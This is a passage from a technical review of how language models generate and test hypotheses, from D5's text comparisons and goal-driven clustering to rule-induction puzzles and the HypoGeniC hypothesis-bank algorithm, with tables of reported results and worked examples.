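The size of the effect also depends on who is rating. The researchers' average rating rose from 1.20 to 1.68 with the goal, but the crowd workers' rose only from 1.44 to 1.56. The crowd workers' ratings barely correlated with the researchers' (0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). Of the models tried as raters, GPT-4 correlated best with the researchers, at 0.45. All of them gave higher ratings to the hypotheses written with the goal, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. But relevance is much harder to measure than validity, and people unfamiliar with the question judge it poorly.

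### The thirteen discoveries

The 3,296 hypotheses mentioned earlier came from OpenD5. The team tested 21 of them with crowd workers and kept 13. To be tested, a hypothesis had to have a relevance of 2, represent a typical use, need no expert knowledge and look likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts. The 13 successes therefore come from a favourable selection.

Each predicate in the table is more common in the first collection named. V is the crowd workers' estimate of validity, and V′ is the model's.

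| Collections compared | Predicate (some shortened) | V | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's and Trump's speeches on immigrants | argues for fair and just treatment of immigrants | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Trump's and Obama's speeches on immigrants | refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Reviews of Air Canada Rogue and of Air Canada | mentions lack of legroom | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Happy moments described by women and by men | mentions children or family | 0.08 | 0.11 |
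| Sentences only one of two classifiers got right, and those only the other did | has an informal tone | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Arguments that GPT-3 Curie misread and a rival model did not, and the reverse | uses positive or uplifting language | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Song lyrics from the 1980s and the 1970s | references violence or aggression | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Sentences from two language-inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI | involves physical activity | 0.13 | 0.37 |
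| Tweets by bots and by people | contains business, finance or trading keywords | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| ABC headlines from 2010 and 2014 | mentions disasters and crimes | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| ABC headlines from 2020 and 2019 | discusses coronavirus | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| A cluster of Wikipedia texts and the rest | references pop culture | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| A cluster of poems and the rest | uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.09 | 0.45 |

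Some of these results, such as the finding that news in 2020 was about coronavirus, are checks on the system more than discoveries. Others suggest a cause to investigate. The SNLI sentences mention walking and climbing, probably because people wrote them as captions for photographs. Curie may have judged whether an argument "undermines the claim" by its negative tone, which would explain its trouble with cheerful arguments.

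The finding about headlines on disasters and crimes is doubtful. Its p-value is 0.0703, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% sets a threshold of 0.10 × 13/21, or 0.062, for the thirteenth of 21 candidates. Applying the procedure strictly would most likely have kept 12 candidates.

The model's estimate, V′, is higher than the crowd workers' estimate, V, in every row, averaging 0.29 against 0.12. Part of the gap may come from hesitant answers, which pull V towards zero. The gap also affected the test, because the team chose the number of texts to rate assuming V′ was about right. With true effects less than half that size, some of the eight failures may be real differences that the sample was too small to confirm.

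V′ is more useful for ranking hypotheses than for estimating their V. Zhong and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.71 between V′ and V. The 13 rows above give the same figure, so the reported correlation seems to leave out the eight candidates that failed. With so few points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

### What the method misses

Zhong and colleagues list several weaknesses of their system, including repetition. On airline reviews, it returned one predicate about rude, unprofessional staff and another about rude, unhelpful staff, and neither validity nor relevance penalises a paraphrase.

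Some predicates also need an expert to judge them. A crowd worker can't reliably tell whether someone's account of a drug experience describes a psychedelic, or whether a contract grants an irrevocable licence.

A predicate can also score well because of its wording. In a comparison of American Airlines reviews with Delta reviews, the system proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Almost no Delta review could satisfy that, however rude Delta's staff were. Removing the airline's name from the predicate would make the test fair.

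Finding a difference doesn't show what causes it. For example, women's descriptions of happy moments mention family more often than men's, but this may be because women mention other people of every kind more often. Raters who associate women's activities with family could also bias the result by seeing family in texts that don't mention it.

The researchers also tried to train a better proposer without human help, on the principle that checking a hypothesis is easier than writing one. Flan-T5 read two groups of four texts each, wrote eight hypotheses about how the groups differed, and scored them itself. The researchers then trained it on 30,000 of these problems to produce the highest-scoring hypothesis.

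The model's own estimate of validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while the crowd workers' estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.10 (p = 0.02). The improvement is probably real, but it is only a fifth as large as the increase in the model's own scores, because the training mostly optimized for a flawed judge.

### Sorting texts by the user's goal

D5 requires two collections to compare, but analysts often have only one. They usually start with clustering, in which a program sorts texts into groups of similar items. Clustering has the same problem, because texts can be similar in topic, tone or language, and the texts alone don't show which of these the analyst has in mind.

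*Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) introduced a method that clusters texts according to a goal, such as "cluster based on sentiment", and defines each cluster by a predicate. A proposer model takes the goal and some of the texts and generates 30 to 50 predicates. A second model checks whether each predicate is true of each text. The method then selects K of the predicates so that, as far as possible, each text satisfies exactly one.

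If mₓ is the number of chosen predicates that text x satisfies, the cost of the text is

1 if mₓ = 0 (no cluster covers the text)
0 if mₓ = 1
λ(mₓ − 1) if mₓ > 1 (clusters overlap)

The weight λ sets the penalty for overlap relative to the penalty for leaving a text out, and the team usually set it to 0.5. Suppose there are five texts and four candidate clusters. Cluster 1 contains texts 2 and 5, cluster 2 contains text 1, cluster 3 contains texts 3 and 4, and cluster 4 contains texts 3 and 5. Choosing clusters 1, 2 and 3 puts every text in exactly one cluster, so the penalty is 0. Replacing cluster 3 with cluster 4 leaves out text 4 and puts text 5 in two clusters, so the penalty is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A standard optimisation program searches for the selection with the lowest penalty.

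Wang and colleagues tested the method on collections with known groups, scoring each result from 0 to 100 by how well its groups matched the known ones. They compared it with Instructor, which turns texts into lists of numbers according to a written instruction and then groups texts with similar numbers. The two scored nearly the same, 70 and 69, when sorting New York Times articles by topic. When the goal was to sort the same articles by location, the new method scored 76 and Instructor 54.

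They also wrote a set of texts that vary in topic, language and style. When they asked for the texts to be grouped by language, the new method scored 97, while Instructor scored 25, slightly worse than random assignment. Instructor evidently sorted by topic regardless of the instruction. A traditional topic model scored 83 on language, presumably because texts in different languages share few words.

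Style was harder. The method scored 31, close to the random score of 27, and 45 with GPT-4 as the proposer.

On 12 realistic problems, the eight chosen clusters covered only 66% of the texts on average, whereas ordinary clustering assigns every text to a cluster. Wang and colleagues argue that leaving texts out is more honest than forcing them into groups where they don't belong. They also found that the categories didn't always follow the user's goal. One set of categories for arguments against spanking included "employs rhetorical questions", which describes how people argue rather than their reasons.

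Later work has kept the premise that the user's question should direct the search. *ClusterFusion* (2025) argues that clustering is an incomplete task until the user specifies a goal. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) uses predicates as the parameters of statistical models.

### The same design for pictures

VisDiff, the system from *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, applies the D5 design to images but leaves out the goal, so it searches only for descriptions that are more often true of one set than of the other. GPT-4 reads captions of 20 images from each set and proposes differences. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase, then scores every image against every proposal.

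The ranking score is the classification accuracy from 2022, except that CLIP scores replace human judgment in deciding which of two images fits the phrase better.

The researchers built a benchmark of 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as men wearing Rolex watches versus men wearing Omega watches, VisDiff's first answer was right 61% of the time, and one of its first five was right 80% of the time. When a model judged each image yes or no instead of giving a graded score, VisDiff's first answer was right 38% of the time. Graded scores distinguish weak matches from strong ones. They also take less computation, because CLIP processes each image only once, however many phrases are tested.

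The researchers used VisDiff to compare ImageNet, the standard collection for testing image recognition, with a new version that other researchers had built in 2019 by copying the original procedure. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new version. VisDiff's top description of it was "photos taken from Instagram". Some of the new pictures date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly, and the original ones are all older. The researchers conjecture that this difference may help explain the lower accuracy.

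VisDiff also suggested that two widely used recognition models made more mistakes on pictures with people in them. The researchers checked this finding more directly, using a separate program to find the pictures with people. The models were 2.7 and 3.6 points less accurate on those.

VisDiff's main weakness is its captions, which tend to be generic. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaced them with structured descriptions of each whole set and kept the rest of VisDiff's design. The results were better in five of six comparisons.

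### Which differences do users care about?

When the texts are answers from two chatbots, researchers can also use users' preferences to decide which differences matter. Many users choose the answer they prefer from two responses to the same question. A difference is relevant if it helps predict their choices, so nobody has to rate its relevance by hand.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on this idea. A "vibe" is a scale on which two answers can differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes scales. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair is higher on each scale. Each model judges every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and if its choice changes, the pair counts as a tie.

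The system keeps a scale if the two judges agree reasonably often and one chatbot consistently scores higher on it. It then uses these scales to guess which chatbot wrote each answer, and asks GPT-4o for new scales that would separate the pairs it guessed wrong. Dunlap and colleagues found that repeating this process stopped helping after three to five rounds.

A test of the system used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Llama 3, a free model from Meta, was about as popular there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it did worse on standard tests. The system found that Llama's answers were funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics, and voters tended to like all three traits. Using ten scales of its own, the system could tell Llama's answers from its rivals' 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a fixed list of ten obvious scales.

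But it predicted the voters' choices only about 60% of the time, and the fixed list did just as well. The discovered scales were better at describing how the chatbots differ than at explaining what people want. Even when a scale predicts votes, the quality it measures may not be the reason for them. For example, voters may prefer an answer because it is accurate, and accurate answers may also seem more engaging.

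Another test of VibeCheck used an earlier study in which 200 people compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers. Their observations were summarized in ten points. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that ChatGPT makes up facts and takes questions too literally. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the proposer, a GPT model, has trouble detecting the faults of GPT models.

### Two later comparisons

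Since 2025 the main alternative to asking a language model for differences has been the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representation of a text into thousands of separate features. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted how often each feature occurred in each collection of texts and turned the largest gaps into hypotheses. They found, for instance, that xAI's Grok-4 points out ambiguities in a question 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. On average their hypotheses described larger differences than those from two systems modelled on VibeCheck, and the language-model approach cost two to eight times as much.

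Kempf and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with an improved language-model method. They found the two approaches about equal in how often a hypothesis applied to new answers and how often it then identified the right model. One reason the two studies disagree is that Jiang and colleagues compared gaps in frequency, which is one of the combined scores that Kempf and colleagues criticise.

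The two methods' findings also differ. Both found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, but the feature-based method described this as more use of the pipe and hyphen characters. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, only the language-model method reported that the answers had become much shorter (68 tokens on average, down from 496). Only the feature-based method explicitly reported that the Gemini preview used more mathematical notation.

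Kempf and colleagues also had to decide which true differences are worth reporting. They had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was from 1 to 5, with low marks for those that only restated the prompt or described superficial formatting. This is the relevance scale again, but with the same general goal for every comparison. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and say that only relative scores are informative. They recommend that a person check any hypothesis with serious consequences.

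## 2023 onwards: inducing exact rules from a few examples

Most reviews of a cramped airline never mention legroom, and that does not count against the hypothesis that its passengers complain about legroom more often. Exact rules are less forgiving. A rule such as "reverse the list" must give the right output for every example, and one failure refutes it. He and Chen define hypothesis generation in this strict sense, as finding a statement h such that

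h ⊨ (o₁ ∧ o₂ ∧ … ∧ oₙ)

In words, if h is true, then all the observations o₁ to oₙ must follow. Hardly any hypothesis about reviews or headlines meets that definition, but the rule behind a puzzle can. Puzzles also have known answers and no noise, so researchers use them to test whether language models can work out a rule from examples at all.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a hidden rule turns [3, 8, 5] into [8] and [4, 1] into [4]. "Keep the largest number" fits both examples. So does "keep the numbers above the mean", since the means are about 5.3 and 2.5. The two rules give different outputs for [2, 9, 8], which has a mean of about 6.3. The first gives [9] and the second gives [9, 8]. Choosing between them requires the correct output for a list like this one.

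A model that stops at the first rule it generates may therefore be right only by luck. If it writes down several candidates, it can keep both rules until another example eliminates one. The remaining rule may still be wrong. If the answer for [2, 9, 8] is [9], "keep the first number above 3" and "keep the largest number" both fit all three examples, and a list like [5, 9] is needed to distinguish them.

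### Putting the rule into words

Language models could often continue a pattern before anyone had checked whether they could state the rule behind it. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) gave models five input-output pairs and asked for the instruction that connected them. The 24 tasks ranged from copying a word's first letter to rewriting a sentence in formal language.

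Instruction Induction scored each instruction by its execution accuracy, which is how well a model did on 100 new inputs when given the instruction without the examples. Instructions written by InstructGPT, the instruction-trained version of GPT-3, had an average execution accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 66.4% for instructions written by people. The original GPT-3, with the same number of parameters, reached 6.5%. It often continued the story in the prompt with "The friend's output was:" instead of writing an instruction. iPrompt, a few months later, scored its instructions in a similar way.

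Execution accuracy depends on both the instruction and the model that carries it out. For plurals, InstructGPT wrote "Add 's' to the end of each word", which is wrong for "child", but a model that recognises the task may still write "children".

In *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners* (2022), Yang, Dong and colleagues used facts written in ordinary prose instead of input-output pairs. For example, a model given descriptions of how Venus flytraps, pitcher plants and sundews catch insects should conclude that a carnivorous plant probably has a trapping structure. The researchers collected 1,200 pairs of rules and facts. GPT-J proposed rules, and four filters, also built on GPT-J, checked that each rule agreed with the facts, was true of the world, was more general than the facts and was not trivial.

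People judged 45% of the unfiltered rules to be good. Filters trained on 546 labelled rules raised this share to 70%, but they also removed nearly half of the good rules. Filters that used only prompting raised it to just 48%.

The rules in this dataset are general knowledge about subjects such as botany and physics, so GPT-J could have recalled them from its training instead of inducing them from the examples. Later researchers therefore turned to artificial puzzles, whose rules a model is less likely to have seen.

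### Hypotheses as programs

Artificial puzzles also allow a stricter check than a verifier model can give. A hypothesis in words can be read in more than one way, whereas a program gives the same output every time. But programs contain many details that distract from the idea, so Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, proposed rules in words and then turned them into programs to check them.

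GPT-4 reads the examples and writes up to 64 hypotheses in words. It then condenses them into eight and writes eight Python programs for each. A computer runs every program on the examples, and the first program to get them all right answers the test question. If none does, GPT-4 receives the wrong outputs and error messages and revises the programs, for up to three rounds. If still no program gets every example right, the one that gets the most right answers the test question.

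The hardest test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles in which one grid of coloured squares turns into another. The team also used a one-dimensional version of ARC, a set of puzzles about lists of numbers called List Functions, and a set of text-editing tasks called SyGuS.

| Puzzles solved by GPT-4 | Direct answer | Programs only | Hypotheses, then programs |
|---|---|---|---|
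| ARC (100 puzzles) | 17% | 23% | 30% |
| One-dimensional ARC (108) | 39.6% | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| List Functions (100) | 31% | 59% | 69% |
| SyGuS (89) | not tested | 94.3% | 94.3% |

Writing a hypothesis first helped on three of the four sets. GPT-4 failed five SyGuS tasks, three of which had mistakes in their examples, so there was little room for improvement on that set. The team also scored GPT-4 on the same SyGuS examples it had seen, as is usual for that set.

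On ARC, the 64 hypotheses included a correct one for only 49 of the 100 puzzles. When a person picked out the correct hypothesis, GPT-4 turned it into a working program for 33 of those 49. With hypotheses written by people, it solved 45 puzzles. GPT-4 therefore failed more often at finding the rule than at programming it, though both failures were common. The system condensed the hypotheses before testing them because testing each one cost up to $1.50, or nearly $100 a puzzle for all 64.

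All but one of the programs that fitted all the examples also answered the test question correctly. The earlier predicate about bad weather fitted ten airline reviews by luck, but a wrong program seldom reproduces several whole grids exactly. Fitting a few examples is therefore much stronger evidence for a program than for a predicate.

### Propose, select and refine

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, published a similar system a month later, but revised the rule itself and not just the program. GPT-4 proposes N rules, and a symbolic interpreter, an ordinary program that applies a rule exactly, scores each one on the k examples:

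s(h) = (1/k) Σᵢ 1[I(h)(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here I(h)(xᵢ) is the output when the interpreter applies rule h to input xᵢ, and the bracket is 1 if that output is correct and 0 if not. The system keeps the rule with the highest score and stops if that rule fits every example. Otherwise it shows GPT-4 the failures, and GPT-4 writes new rules. For example, "remove the first number" turns [9, 7, 1, 8, 2, 3] into [7, 1, 8, 2, 3]. If the correct output is [7, 1, 8], the system shows GPT-4 both outputs, and GPT-4 might write a rule that also removes the last two numbers.

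The team tested the system on four sets of puzzles. In ACRE, the model has to work out which objects switch on a light. In MiniSCAN, the rule is a small grammar that maps invented words to sequences of colours. For example, "siun mcneilt" might mean "BLUE BLUE BLUE". List Functions has 250 puzzles with eight examples each, and MiniARC uses five-by-five grids. For List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 writes its rules in words and then translates them into Python for the interpreter.

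The table shows the share of puzzles for which GPT-4 got every new example right.

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28% | 0% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| Majority vote of five answers | 29% | 0% | 38.0% | 13.1% |
| Refinement with GPT-4 as its own interpreter | 32% | 0% | 52.0% | 9.2% |
| One rule, no refinement | 45% | 46% | 42.4% | 3.8% |
| Five rules a round, up to three rounds | 59% | 85% | 61.2% | 14.6% |

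Proposing more rules helps, and so does refining them. On List Functions, proposing five candidates instead of one raised the score from 42.4% to 52.4%, three rounds of refinement with one candidate each raised it to 52.8%, and doing both raised it to 61.2%. The baselines had no interpreter, so comparisons with them are partly between GPT-4 with a tool and GPT-4 without one. MiniARC was the exception, as GPT-4 got 33.1% of individual new grids right by answering directly and only 18.7% by finding a rule.

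On MiniSCAN, the system did better with one candidate rule per round (95%) than with five (85%). Qiu and colleagues suspect that choosing among more rules by their fit to 14 examples favoured rules that didn't generalise. The system has no held-out data to use for that choice. Researchers later used this loop as a baseline on noisy social data, where there was no exact rule to find.

### Missing induction or weak execution?

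Qiu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to apply its own proposed rules to new inputs without the interpreter. It did worse on all four sets.

| Puzzles | New examples right, interpreter | New examples right, GPT-4 | Whole puzzles right, interpreter | Whole puzzles right, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 82.5% | 77.8% | 59% | 47% |
| MiniSCAN | 93.3% | 67.6% | 85% | 0% |
| List Functions | 71.2% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
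| MiniARC | 18.7% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

The researchers concluded that language models are "phenomenal hypothesis proposers" but "puzzling inductive reasoners". The scoring exaggerates the fall from 85% to 0% on MiniSCAN, because a puzzle counts as solved only if the model gets all ten new examples right. A model that gets 67.6% of examples right, with errors spread at random, would do that only about 2% of the time. GPT-4 still misapplied its grammar about a third of the time.

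This is mostly evidence of weak execution. On List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 turned its own rule into Python, which the interpreter then ran. A model that can turn a rule into correct code has understood the rule in the sense that matters here, even if it makes mistakes when applying it without a computer. Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence because they gave GPT-4 rules that people had written. With those rules, it solved 45% of the ARC puzzles by writing programs but only 19% by working out the grids itself.

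Other findings do point to weak induction. GPT-4 tended to adjust a failed rule instead of looking for a new one. For one list puzzle, it first proposed removing the value 2, then changed the rule to removing 6 if the list contains a 6 and removing 2 otherwise. If the first idea was badly wrong, such changes seldom fixed it.

A second weakness was sensitivity to errors in the examples. The team corrupted one of the eight examples in each List Functions puzzle by changing one or two numbers in the output. The share of puzzles solved fell from 35.6% to 15.6% for GPT-3.5 and from 36.0% to 13.2% for Anthropic's Claude 2. GPT-4 also did substantially worse with the full loop, but when it wrote a single rule without refinement, its share fell only from 42.4% to 38.8%. The loop may have contributed to the drop because it stops early only when a rule fits every example, and it keeps showing the model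 the corrupted example as an error to fix.

People have trouble with noise too. In a smaller study, raters compared rules written by GPT-4 and by crowd workers, judging whether each rule was at least as faithful to the examples as its rival. When the team added noise without warning that some examples might be wrong, the share of rules that met this standard fell by 58% for GPT-4 and 39% for the crowd workers. With a warning, the falls were 31% and 34%, so much of GPT-4's disadvantage came from the lack of a warning.

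Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, found the opposite gap, in which models gave right answers without being able to state the rule. One of their rules replaces the first two of three numbers with the sum of the last two, so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. Given five examples of a rule, GPT-4o stated it correctly 41% of the time but got a new case right 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 44% and 79%.

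The models seem to have relied on similar examples. Someone who has seen that [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7] can make a good guess at [3, 4, 7]. On lists of five numbers, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time when all the examples were close to the new case, 66% when the researchers chose them at random, and 49% when they were all far from it. Correct predictions are therefore poor evidence that a model has found a rule, and the purpose of hypothesis generation is to state the rule. Qiu's refinement loop raised the share of correctly stated rules from 46% to 66% on one set, though showing GPT-4o five solved puzzles first gave 63%.

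### What newer models can do

Newer models no longer have much trouble applying their own rules. *MatheMagic* (2025) describes a test that changes the rules of arithmetic so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training. Models accurately applied the rules they stated, however many examples they had seen. But those rules often didn't fit the examples, and this problem got worse as the number of examples grew. Qiu and colleagues had found the reverse in 2023, when models were good at proposing rules but poor at applying them.

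Most models also did better when given only the rule than when given only 512 examples. GPT-5 was an exception, scoring 87.7% from 512 examples and 83.7% from the rule alone, so by late 2025 at least one model could induce an unfamiliar rule about as well as it could follow one.

List Functions is no longer very difficult either. The 2025 study *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* found that hypothesis search learns these rules about as well as people do, and that it is still limited by the quality of the hypotheses and the effort needed to repair programs. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a system that proposed five rules per search matched people's accuracy on the 250 puzzles far better than an older program that searched through 500,000 rules.

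Rules with several interacting parts have been harder to induce. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on rules that rewrite strings of letters, such as "a becomes b when it follows b". With two letters and a rule that looks at two characters at a time, the outputs for six strings (a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb) are enough to identify the rule. An ordinary algorithm can always find the rule from such a sample, and the prompt told the models what kind of rule to look for.

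Even the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, did badly. On puzzles with four letters, three rules and a window of four characters, it found between 63% and 73% of the individual rules. But its full set of rules reproduced all the examples in only one to three puzzles out of ten, depending on the type of rule. The other five models did not reproduce all the examples in any of these puzzles.

On the benchmark's leaderboard, o3-mini scored only 5.69%, partly because puzzles with a window of four carry about 86% of the weight and no model solved any of them. With weights that favour the hard puzzles less, it scored 33.93%.

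The models did worse when given extra examples. With four or five times as many as necessary, they almost never found rules that fitted all of them. Repeating the same examples to the same prompt length did much less harm, so the decline came from the new information and not just the length. No scores for later models appear to be public. GPT-5 used 512 examples in the arithmetic test, which suggests that this weakness has at least shrunk, but that test is a different task.

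There is less evidence of progress on noisy examples. *Patterns Over Principles* (early 2025) reports that models coped with noise when the rule was familiar, such as the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. With unfamiliar rules, they fell back on known patterns or kept changing their proposed rules, and even the best reasoning model tested was unstable. Tests since then have mostly used clean examples.

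Some of the newest tests let the model choose its own examples. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), a model can run a hidden function on any inputs before it submits code for the function. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) uses games in which the player proposes tests to find a hidden rule, and it draws on research into confirmation bias, the habit of testing only cases that one expects to fit. In such a game, a model that believed the rule was "keep the largest number" could test [1, 2, 9], but this would not rule out "keep the numbers above the mean", which gives the same answer. Testing [2, 9, 8] would distinguish the two rules, because the second keeps both 9 and 8.

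## 2024: revising a bank of hypotheses as labelled examples arrive

A hypothesis about people's behaviour, unlike the rule of a puzzle, holds only on average, and several can be partly true at once. A method for behavioural data therefore has to score each hypothesis over many examples and keep more than one.

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HypoGeniC, an algorithm that keeps a bank of hypotheses and goes through labelled examples one at a time. A labelled example is an observation with its outcome, such as two headlines and a record of which drew more clicks. When the hypotheses in the bank get enough examples wrong, a language model writes new hypotheses from those examples.

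### Why not use one long prompt?

Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with the obvious alternative of putting all the labelled examples into one prompt and asking for hypotheses. Models may make poor use of many examples in a single prompt, and the procedure doesn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, so there is no way to tell which to keep. GPT-3.5, one of the three models they used, also could not take in all the training examples at once.

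Models can now read much longer prompts, but length was only part of the problem. In the string-rewriting puzzles of InductionBench, models did worse when given more examples than they needed. Agarwal and Yamada, in *Hypothesis-Driven Reasoning for Large Language Models*, describe the same failure with examples that mix text and other media. The prompt contains enough information, but the model doesn't extract the pattern from it. They too address it by storing explicit hypotheses.

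HypoGeniC works more like the training of an ordinary classifier, which makes predictions on labelled examples and changes when they are wrong. But HypoGeniC changes a list of sentences that a person can read, instead of numbers.

### How the bank changes

The model first reads ten labelled examples and writes the initial hypotheses. Zhou and colleagues tried banks with room for 3 or 20 hypotheses.

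For each further example, the program picks the k hypotheses with the highest scores, usually 2 from the small bank or 10 from the large one. The model uses each hypothesis on its own to predict the outcome. The program compares the predictions with the recorded outcome and updates the scores.

If enough of the hypotheses give the wrong answer for an example, it goes into a pool. Once the pool contains ten examples, the model reads them and writes new hypotheses, one for the small bank or five for the large one. The program then empties the pool, ranks old and new hypotheses together and keeps the highest-scoring ones that fit in the bank. The number of wrong answers needed to put an example in the pool rises steadily during training, so the bank changes often at the start and seldom near the end.

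Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of tweets. One hypothesis in the bank, that tweets with commands like "RT this" get more retweets, scores 0.71. Another, that tweets with a link get fewer, scores 0.32. From the examples that were predicted wrongly, the model writes a new hypothesis, that tweets naming people, places or organisations get more retweets. It scores 0.83 and goes to the top of the bank.

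The link hypothesis in this illustration shows that HypoGeniC lacks a step for reversing hypotheses that are usually wrong, which instead drop out. When there are only two possible answers, a hypothesis that is right at most 32% of the time would be right at least 68% of the time if reversed, provided the model always gives an answer. In this case, the opposite claim, that links bring more retweets, does appear in the team's final list of findings.

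New hypotheses also start with an advantage because the program first scores each one on the pool of wrong examples, which the model has just read to write it. This is the "mentions bad weather" problem again, where a hypothesis looks good on the data it came from. Zhou and colleagues noticed that hypotheses written late in training had biased scores, so they also test each new one on the ten initial examples. That reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, so the scores in the bank can't replace a test on held-out data.

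### A score that favours the untested

If the program always used the hypotheses with the best record, a good one that had an unlucky start would never be tried again. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but also needs to try the others enough to know how good they are. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each machine's record, with larger bonuses for machines the gambler has tried less.

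In HypoGeniC, each hypothesis is a machine and each test on an example is a play. The score of hypothesis i is

rᵢ = (share of its predictions that were right) + α √(ln t / nᵢ)

Here t is the number of examples the program has processed, nᵢ is the number it has tested hypothesis i on, and α sets the size of the bonus. Zhou and colleagues used α = 0.5.

Suppose the program has gone through 30 examples. One hypothesis was right on 14 of 20 and another on 3 of 5. Their scores are

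0.70 + 0.5 √(ln 30 / 20) ≈ 0.70 + 0.21 = 0.91
0.60 + 0.5 √(ln 30 / 5) ≈ 0.60 + 0.41 = 1.01

The second hypothesis has the worse record but the higher score, so if only one place is left in the top k, the second hypothesis gets it. If it then gets the next five examples wrong, it has been right on 3 of 10 and its score drops to about 0.60, so the program has used five tests to identify a poor hypothesis.

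The bonus shrinks as a hypothesis is tested on more examples. After 200 examples, it is 0.26 for a hypothesis tested on 20 of them and 0.08 for one tested on all 200.

Unlike the gambler, who plays one machine at a time from a fixed set, HypoGeniC tests several hypotheses on each example and keeps adding new ones. Mathematical guarantees about the original method therefore don't automatically apply to it.

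The score also measures something different from validity. The model uses the hypothesis to guess the outcome itself, and the program counts correct guesses.

### Four ways to predict from a finished bank

During training, the model uses each hypothesis alone. Afterwards it can combine them, which is useful because a hypothesis may apply to only some of the examples. In the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, most hypotheses described either genuine reviews or fake ones but not both. Zhou and colleagues tried four ways of predicting:

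- **Best single hypothesis.** The model uses whichever hypothesis had the highest accuracy in training.
- **Filter and vote.** The model decides which of the top hypotheses are relevant to the new item and makes a prediction with each. Each prediction counts in proportion to the hypothesis's training accuracy. If one relevant hypothesis with an accuracy of 0.70 points to "genuine" and two with 0.62 and 0.60 point to "fake", then "fake" wins by 1.22 to 0.70.
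- **One-step choice.** The model sees each hypothesis along with five training examples that it predicted correctly. It picks the hypothesis whose examples look most like the new item and applies it, all in one prompt.
- **Two-step choice.** The model picks a hypothesis in the same way, but applies it in a second prompt that doesn't contain the examples.

Before a one-step or two-step choice, the program removes near-duplicates. It measures how similar two hypotheses are by the overlap between the examples they got right, regardless of wording. If one was right on examples 1 to 4 and the other on examples 2 to 5, their similarity is 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. The limit for the large bank was 0.7, so the program would not keep both. Among the sets of hypotheses within the limit, it chooses the one with the highest total accuracy.

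### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues chose four prediction tasks whose answers the models were unlikely to know already. They used up to 200 training examples and 300 test examples for each task.

The first task, shoe sales, uses invented customers, each with an age, a height, a gender, and a bag and clothes of various colours. The model has to predict which of six shoe colours a customer will buy, and customers always buy shoes that match their shirt. Because the rule is known, the task tests whether the method can find it.

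The other three use real data. The review dataset contains 800 genuine and 800 invented reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, and people do no better than chance at telling them apart. The headline data come from experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. The task is to say which of two headlines drew more clicks. The tweet data contain 13,174 pairs of tweets, each pair by the same author on the same topic, and the task is to say which tweet got more retweets.

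The language models were Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5 and Mistral's open model Mixtral, all from 2023. The main comparison was with few-shot prompting, in which the model sees three labelled examples and then answers. The team also fine-tuned RoBERTa and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 as classifiers, on 200 and on 1,000 examples.

| Accuracy on test items (%) | Shoe sales | Fake reviews | Headlines | Tweets |
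|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, few-shot | 75.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude 2.1, HypoGeniC | 100 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Mixtral, few-shot | 79.0 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
| Mixtral, HypoGeniC | 98.0 | 68.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 49.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5, HypoGeniC | 100 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 61.0 |
| **Average gain over few-shot (points)** | 31.7 | 13.9 | 3.3 | 24.9 |
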